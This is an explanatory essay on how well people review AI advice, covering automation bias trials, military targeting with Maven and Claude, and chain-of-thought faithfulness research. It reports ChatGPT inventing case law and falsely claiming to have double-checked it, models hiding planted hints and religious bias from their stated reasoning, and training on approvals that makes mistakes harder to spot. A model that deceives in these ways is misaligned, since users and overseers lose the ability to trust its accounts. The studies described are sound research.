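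When a model is wrong in 5% of cases, right advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice, so small changes in how often a reviewer overrules right advice have a large effect on the total number of errors. She reduces that total only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice. For a model that is wrong in 1% of cases, she must be more than 99 times as likely. As models improve, reviewers have to become more discerning or see only the doubtful cases.

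If the 300 mistakes she corrects are missed bleeds and the 285 she introduces are needless scans, she is still well worth having.

The result gets worse when the reviewer relies on the model's own summary. Suppose that half of the wrong advice comes from faulty reasoning and half from summaries that omit a decisive fact, such as Ruth Alder's warfarin. A doctor who reads only the summary might still catch 60% of the faulty reasoning, but perhaps only 10% of the omissions, when something a patient mentions makes her suspicious. She would catch 35% of the wrong advice overall, and the combined error rate would rise to 6.1%, which is higher than if the clinic used the model without her.

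### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers can measure how well doctors resist wrong advice by deliberately giving it to them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

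Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the raw gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on those cases.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag, probably explains only part of this. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so even a physician who rejected every planted error would have had less help than that group. With a third group working without ChatGPT, the study could have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The share of wrong advice was also far higher than any hospital would tolerate, which may have made some physicians more suspicious than they would be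 at work.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that a model made by itself. The model was part of a dermatology assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. The study used the decide-first design described earlier. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own answer.

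The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But CORA was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. The physicians answering the questions might have scored higher by accepting everything CORA suggested, although the 82.6% and 87.5% figures do not cover exactly the same questions.

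In 48 decisions a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65%. The sources made a large difference:

| How the physician judged CORA's sources | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| None supported CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused the whole difference, because the most plausible mistakes may also come with the most plausible sources. Still, a doctor who checks a recommendation by looking at the evidence the system selected, as a reviewer with little time naturally would, may become more confident in a mistake.

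Other experiments seem more reassuring, partly because of how researchers report them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system that was not a language model. Wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments with right advice, so the chance of giving in to wrong advice must have been higher. Right advice led them to correct only 29 assessments, so their changes did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make them overturn correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

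*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported 12 harmful adoptions of wrong AI output among 5,264 observations. The system, again not a language model, was wrong in only 120 of these, so the pathologists harmfully adopted about 10% of its errors, a more relevant rate than the 0.2% of all observations. That is still a good result. Like the radiologists in the blood-clot study, the pathologists could look at the images themselves.

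A trial with real patients also found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by specialists who had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did hardly better than chance. This is evidence against busy doctors simply pasting in what a model writes, but weaker evidence that they catch errors, because the notes could look alike whether the doctors had corrected the chatbot or ignored it.

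### People and AI compared with either alone

In a 2024 trial with 50 American physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A 2026 trial found larger benefits for doctors, whether they saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using the model again did not outperform the model alone.

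The pattern extends well beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

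People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate for this second comparison was positive, though not clearly different from zero.

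The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust their own judgment over a model's. For example, people who can hardly tell a fake online review from a real one also can't tell whether a model's recommendation about it is good. If this is right, human review works best where the model is worse at the task than the reviewer, but hospitals will increasingly want models for tasks that the models do better than people.

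Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine newer experiments, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

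These averages do not mean that a hospital should remove the doctor, who can still learn things from a patient that are not in the file. The hospital cannot know whether the doctor or the model will do better until it tests both. But if it compares doctors using a model only with doctors working alone, it will probably find an improvement, and may never learn that its doctors are replacing some of the model's correct answers with wrong ones.

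### Reliance that grows with use

Most experiments last an hour or two, while a caseworker may use the same tool for years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the answers later became wrong, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it suggests that a short trial could overestimate how well reviewers will perform in their second year.

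*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms in which radiologists also often failed to catch wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists first read ten images with suggestions, supposedly from a new AI product, that were all correct. The researchers then made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers did not test a group whose first ten suggestions included mistakes, so it is uncertain how much the initial correct suggestions contributed to these drops.

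Growing reliance is partly a sensible response to a good tool. If a caseworker handles 40 files a day and the model is wrong on 1% of them, she will encounter an error about twice a week. Properly checking every file, at ten minutes each, would take her more than 16 hours for each error she could find, and her manager would notice the time but probably not the error.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an observation from 1983 by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that an operator who gets little practice is least prepared when she has to take over. A doctor who has read summaries for three years may have become slower at finding the important letter in a sixty-page file, the skill she would need to catch a bad summary.

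Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents, which carry out many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. Users who face a stream of requests stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as signs of success and trains the model on them, tired reviewers' approvals will reinforce output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This can unintentionally make the model's mistakes harder to notice.

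One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while someone using an agent has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This reply is less convincing for a tool that summarises one file at a time. Their paper collects earlier studies and adds no experiment, and some of the evidence, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays, comes from tasks very different from hospital work. The loss of skill is plausible enough to plan for, but nobody knows how fast it happens among doctors or caseworkers who use language models.

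### When review makes a poor tool acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies with such rules and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies still give flawed tools legitimacy, because an agency that could not defend a tool's accuracy can point to the official who checks its output. Green would require the agency to show first that the tool is suitable for the decision, and then that its proposed oversight works in practice. The public would have a say before the agency could use the tool.

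The newer experiments support a milder version of his first conclusion. CORA's users resisted its mistakes in 65% of the cases where they already had the right answer. That makes human review a useful safeguard, though probably a weaker one than legislators imagine when they require it by law.

His point about legitimacy holds even if reviewers are fairly good. If the reviewer from the first example used a tool that is wrong in 20% of cases, the combined error rate would be 10.4%. She would almost halve the errors, and the agency could truthfully say that a trained official examines every case, but about one decision in ten would still be wrong. Without the promise of review, the agency might never have been allowed to use such a tool.

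Once an agency has a poor tool, it would do worse without a reviewer, as defenders of oversight rules can point out. Green objects to the earlier decision to adopt the tool. The Home Office illustrates the difficulty when it replies that caseworkers, not its asylum tools, make the decisions, without saying how many bad summaries the caseworkers notice.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a second randomised trial by the team in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw two warnings. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other used a number and a traffic light to rate the advice on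 each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot show which warning helped. The traffic light probably helped more, since a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which cases to doubt. But the errors in the trial were easy for the light to flag, because the researchers had inserted them by hand and other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When several models make the same mistake naturally, the light may be green. A clinic that wanted to adopt the traffic light would have to test it on errors its own model had made.

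Feedback also seems to help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. People working with AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone when they received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without feedback. These results come from different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. In Kenya, unresolved red alerts also became less common after Penda began coaching clinicians and regularly reporting figures on each one's responses.

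Ms Alder's clinic could provide feedback by finding out which discharged patients later went to a hospital with a bleed. This would be much harder for an asylum office, which may never learn of a wrongful removal.

An organisation can also divide the work between a person and the model, instead of asking the person to judge everything the model does. For example, a language model might search a file for every mention of a medicine while the doctor assesses the patient. In the 2026 meta-analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison is also between separate experiments.

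Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, in addition to the task rotation and practice without the AI mentioned earlier. They also recommend removing targets that reward speed and ensuring that reviewers don't benefit from approving an output. Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and their effect on people who review language model output has yet to be tested. Training should not be the only measure, since the physicians in both trials in Pakistan had already received it.

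Their most useful proposal may be the canary, a known error that the organisation plants in the output to see whether the reviewer finds it. Staff must remove any canary she misses before it can do harm. Canaries let the organisation estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches, which it cannot learn from ordinary records of overrides. A precise estimate requires many canaries. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With the other figures from the first example, the combined error rate would be between 3.8% and 6.1%, so the hospital would still not know whether she improves on the model's 5%. If she finds 60 of 100, the range is roughly 4.4% to 5.4%, which still includes 5%. A large hospital could pool results from many reviewers, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones.

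Organisations can also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff who know about it may learn to keep files open longer without reading them.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

In military targeting, reviewers face these problems under extreme time pressure. US forces plan and coordinate operations with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Military Times reports that the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and produces strike plans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), it draws on more than 150 data inputs and is used after intelligence is first collected and before the later stages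 of review.

The language model's role in Maven is known only from press reports and outside experts. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, reports that Maven's own algorithms find potential targets in intelligence data, while Anthropic's model Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Military Times adds that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that is correct, a military lawyer may start from a finished argument in favour of the strike.

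The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Planners had prepared targets beforehand, so this rate of more than 40 an hour does not measure review time. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Human review does not speed up in the same way. Spending 30 minutes reviewing each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who calls the time operators have to review targets "exceedingly small".

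There is little public evidence on whether Maven makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. That early version used computer vision to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage and had no language model. The analysis therefore bears on the military's general claims about AI, but it cannot show whether Claude has made Maven better or worse.

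### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other counts range from 156 to at least 168. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that was once part of it. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the two by 2017. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

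The latest official findings are from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

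The Pentagon has its own investigation into the strike on the Iranian school. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised to share the truth "when we have it". Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

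Explanations of how the mistake happened therefore depend on officials who spoke anonymously. By their account, the target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Some personnel also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

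Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people rather than AI, because people had supplied the outdated data. These accounts fit the investigators' version. Outdated records were the original error, and overconfidence in the software may have been one reason nobody caught it. None of these accounts establishes that Claude handled this target or made a mistake about it.

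Minab is a real example of reviewers who share the system's blind spot. An official who checked the target against the record in Maven would have found that the two agreed. She could not have seen the analyst's note, just as Ms Alder's doctor could not see the cardiologist's scanned letter. Evidence outside the system was easy to find. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch, and the school had its own website. Mapping the civilians around a target was part of a full civilian-harm team's job, but it is uncertain whether such a team would have looked at this evidence in the time available.

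Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The check could be valuable, but it may also make people more likely to expect the software to catch outdated data. The new function would probably not have found the 2019 note unless somebody had also connected the two databases.

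### The dispute over what the Pentagon may do with Claude

While the military was using Claude, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in conflict over the terms. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The day before the first strikes on Iran, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

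The Pentagon's main argument is that it cannot depend on a model that might stop cooperating. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it pointed to two incidents. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had said that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. It also argued that Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates.

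Anthropic denies that it is a security risk and argues that the government was punishing it for speaking out. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California agreed that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, because the law behind it did not require bad intent by the company. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse.

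Neither side's position specifies how much a person must check before a strike. Anthropic's exclusion covers fully autonomous weapons, so it would allow the uses that the press has described in Iran, where Claude ranked targets and people approved them. It would also allow a commander to approve a target after a few seconds, having seen only what Maven displayed.

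## Whether a model's explanations show the basis of its advice

In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, one of the two lawyers who relied on ChatGPT's invented precedents, was working on Roberto Mata's injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline, and it produced several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When he later asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT falsely replied, in a passage that Berman quotes, that on "double-checking" it had found that the case did exist and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained it. The judge, Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, called the legal analysis in the invented case "gibberish" and fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

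Someone who asks a model to explain an output may want to know what caused it, an argument for believing it, or sources she can check. ChatGPT's reply gave a cause (it had double-checked), an argument (a case in the legal databases must be real) and two databases to search. Only the databases were useful to Schwartz, because he could look for the case there without relying on ChatGPT. At some stage he did look for *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing.

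### Why a model can give an argument without the cause

A language model writes an explanation one token at a time, like any other text. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it continues the conversation with the kind of reason people usually give for such an answer. Berman points out that the model kept no record of the inferences behind its first answer, so it has to reconstruct a reason. ChatGPT had invented *Varghese* because Schwartz asked for cases and it produced text that looked like a case. When it later wrote "I double-checked", it was continuing the conversation as a careful legal assistant would have.

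Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can make the reasoning more informative, because the model can then use it to produce the answer. But the model still has the original input when it answers, so a detail can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Suppose a receptionist has typed "probably nothing" in Ruth Alder's file, and this leads the model to recommend sending her home. Its reasoning may mention only that she did not black out and has not vomited. Both reasons are true and medically relevant, but the model would have recommended a scan without the receptionist's remark.

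### Planting a hint

To test whether stated reasons are faithful, researchers can plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes one version. The researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the wrong answer, the hint is probably the cause. Another model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is

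switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If a model changes its answer after a hint on 200 questions and acknowledges the hint on 50 of them, it scores 25%. The score excludes questions on which the model ignored the hint, so a low score does not mean that hints often mislead the model.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they planted features, such as an answer attributed to an expert, that influenced the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. According to Berman, Turpin's team also found that stereotypes about race and gender affected answers without being acknowledged.

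In 2025 Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so users should not take length as a sign of completeness.

Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on how the answers are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models may mean little.

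Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave more out. In either case, a doctor who sees only the final answer is less likely to see such an influence acknowledged.

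Hints in the user's message may also be the easiest to detect. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. The same clue appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails. When the clue came through the tool, every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring an answer that followed the preference. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

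The experiment was about opinions rather than diagnoses, but clinical systems also fetch most of their information. The receptionist's remark in Ms Alder's file might therefore be less likely to appear in the system's reasoning than the same remark typed by her doctor.

Hospitals have little information for comparing the leading models on faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include them in its safety reports.

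### Removing a reason

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tests whether models' answers to medical questions depend on the reasons they give. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one listed concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, and less often when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

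Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons. However, a reason can matter even if removing it doesn't change the answer. A patient who has hit her head needs a scan if she takes warfarin or keeps vomiting. If both are true, a good doctor would still order the scan without knowing about the vomiting. Easy questions probably contain more of these overlapping clues, which would explain why deletions changed the fewest answers on the easiest questions.

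Some of the answers may also have changed by chance. In one example, about a newborn with a heart defect, the researchers counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a real cause because the answer changed after they removed it. But the syndrome does not appear in the question as printed. The 23.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the stated reasons caused the answers.

The lists were also unstable, which is a stronger reason for doubt. When a model answered the same question ten times, its answer usually stayed the same, but its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3 to 14% on average, depending on the model. Different wording for the same concept may account for some of the variation. Still, a doctor who saw one list would have little reason to treat it as a complete account of what the answer was based on.

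None of these tests examines the model's internal computations. The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal computations.

### Right diagnosis, wrong reading of the image

The stated reasoning can also be wrong as an argument, even when the conclusion is right. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model was asked to describe a medical image, recall relevant knowledge, reason about the case and choose a diagnosis from a list. Its diagnoses were highly accurate, sometimes more accurate than doctors', but it had considerable trouble interpreting the images and often gave flawed reasoning for a correct diagnosis. Barot (2024) discusses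 the study in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article for the French data protection authority.

A doctor who looks at the image can see that the description is wrong. Barot is more worried about a doctor who does not have the image, or who relies on the model's reading of it. The description could mislead such a doctor about the patient, or the doctor might reject a correct diagnosis because the reasoning for it is poor. Newer models may read images better, but a test that scores only the final diagnosis would not show whether they do.

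### Using explanations to predict a model's answers

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They argue that planted hints become a less useful test as models improve, because better models are misled by fewer of them. They instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

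For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculate

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a model's explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors in predictions of its behavior. For example, raising the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors (0.06 / 0.20). A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that explanations contain some information about how the particular model decides, in addition to generally plausible reasons.

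But for 5 to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five of the models that did the predicting were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men, though a reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to let the car drive on again.

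These were yes-or-no questions with a limited number of facts, and the observers were models, not people. The results make it reasonable for a doctor to use an explanation as a clue to how the model might treat similar patients, but do not show that she can rely on the explanation for the patient in front of her.

### What explanations do to users

Even an informative explanation may lead people to worse decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also use a dashboard or one of three chatbots to explore explanations of it, such as which facts about the applicant had mattered most.

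| Explanations | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's right answer when they were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chatbot that returned to the user's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chatbot using GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. Every group did worse than the AI alone. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot were the least likely to keep a correct answer, and they understood less about which facts influenced the AI than users of the other explanations did. The chatbot drew on the same kinds of explanation as the dashboard, so its fluent wording may have made those explanations more persuasive.

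The chatbot that returned to users' own reasons drew on Tim Miller's hypothesis-driven approach. It brought no significant improvement over the ordinary chatbot. The comparison only partly tested Miller's idea, because participants still saw a recommendation, which he would have left out.

People in this experiment gave up correct answers more often when they were shown explanations, even though the explanations came from standard methods for analysing a prediction model. This casts some doubt on the idea that better explanations alone will make human review work. However, the participants were not loan officers, who might be harder to persuade.

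Teaching users where a system fails may work better than showing them its explanations. Barot describes a 2022 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people practised on selected examples, including some where the system was confident and wrong. They became better at deciding when to leave a question to the system. A clinic could train its doctors in the same way, using summaries that left out a medicine, and the model would not need to explain anything.

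### When a good argument is enough

People do not always give the real reasons for their decisions either. Berman imagines a doctor who recommends surgery on intuition but cites studies when the patient asks why. Schwartz changed his explanation. In his first affidavit, he suggested that ChatGPT had misled him into thinking the cases were real. Two weeks later, he declared that he had asked about *Varghese* because he already suspected it was fake. Castel treated these contradictions as evidence of bad faith and could penalise Schwartz for it, but he had no direct access to Schwartz's reasons either.

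Defenders of language models can also argue that the cause of a recommendation often does not matter. Suppose a random draw leads a model to recommend a scan for Ms Alder. The explanation it then generates is that she takes warfarin and that the clinic's protocol requires a scan. The doctor checks the pharmacy record and the protocol and confirms both claims. The doctor now has a good reason to order the scan, whatever caused the recommendation.

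This reply is convincing when someone can settle the decision by checking a few facts. A pharmacist can look up whether two drugs interact, a lawyer can read a precedent, and a caseworker can confirm that an applicant's income is below a fixed limit. Each of them has to open the source and make sure that it applies. In the experiment with the dermatology assistant CORA, doctors often abandoned a right answer when one of the system's sources seemed to support a wrong one.

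The reply is weaker when a decision depends on the absence of something. If the model recommends sending Ms Alder home because she has not blacked out or vomited, the doctor can confirm both facts and still miss the warfarin. To justify the discharge, the doctor needs to know that nothing else in the file counts against it, and she cannot learn that from sources chosen to support the recommendation.

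### When the cause matters

The cause of a model's advice also matters when the same facts could reasonably support either decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one detail of an application at a time. In one example, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. It reasoned in one version that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and in the other that his good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not mention religion as a factor in either case.

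Each explanation could pass as a sensible argument, and a loan officer who checked the figures would find them correct. The officer could detect religion's influence only by comparing the two versions of an application. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. When the decision changed between versions, its responses cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In the hiring test, several models slightly favoured women and applicants whose names suggested they were Black, and they also usually didn't give this as a reason.

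A lender, employer or asylum office that lets a model exercise this kind of judgement needs to run its own comparisons, giving the model the same application with only a detail such as religion changed, because reading the explanations will not reveal hidden discrimination. This is easier with a model than with an official, who would notice the repeated application. The comparisons also need to include changes of wording that keep the meaning the same, since those can alter a model's answer.

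However, the results describe how the system treats groups. A man who was refused a loan cannot learn from them whether his religion made the difference. Repeating his application with a different religion would give only a partial answer if the model's decisions also varied by chance. If the lender owes him the actual reason, it would do better to use a formula whose weights he can inspect.

The cause of a prediction matters for a different reason when a doctor cannot check the prediction directly. Mr Lund's pain score was misleading, and his surgeon could correct the estimate for it only because the program had actually used that score.

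## Who answers when the advice causes harm

Suppose the system at Ruth Alder's clinic leaves the warfarin out of her summary, the doctor sends her home, and a slow bleed leaves her permanently disabled. Her family will want an explanation. They will probably also want someone to accept the blame and someone to pay for her care, and these may be different people. The doctor signed the discharge, but the software company knew more about how often its summaries omit a drug.

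### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had some control over it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can in principle predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame either of them for the harm it causes. He thought society could either stop using these machines, which he did not consider realistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame for a harm.

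Language models seem to fit this argument well. Nobody at the clinic, the software company or the model's developer wrote the sentence that recommends discharge, and none of them could have predicted it for this patient.

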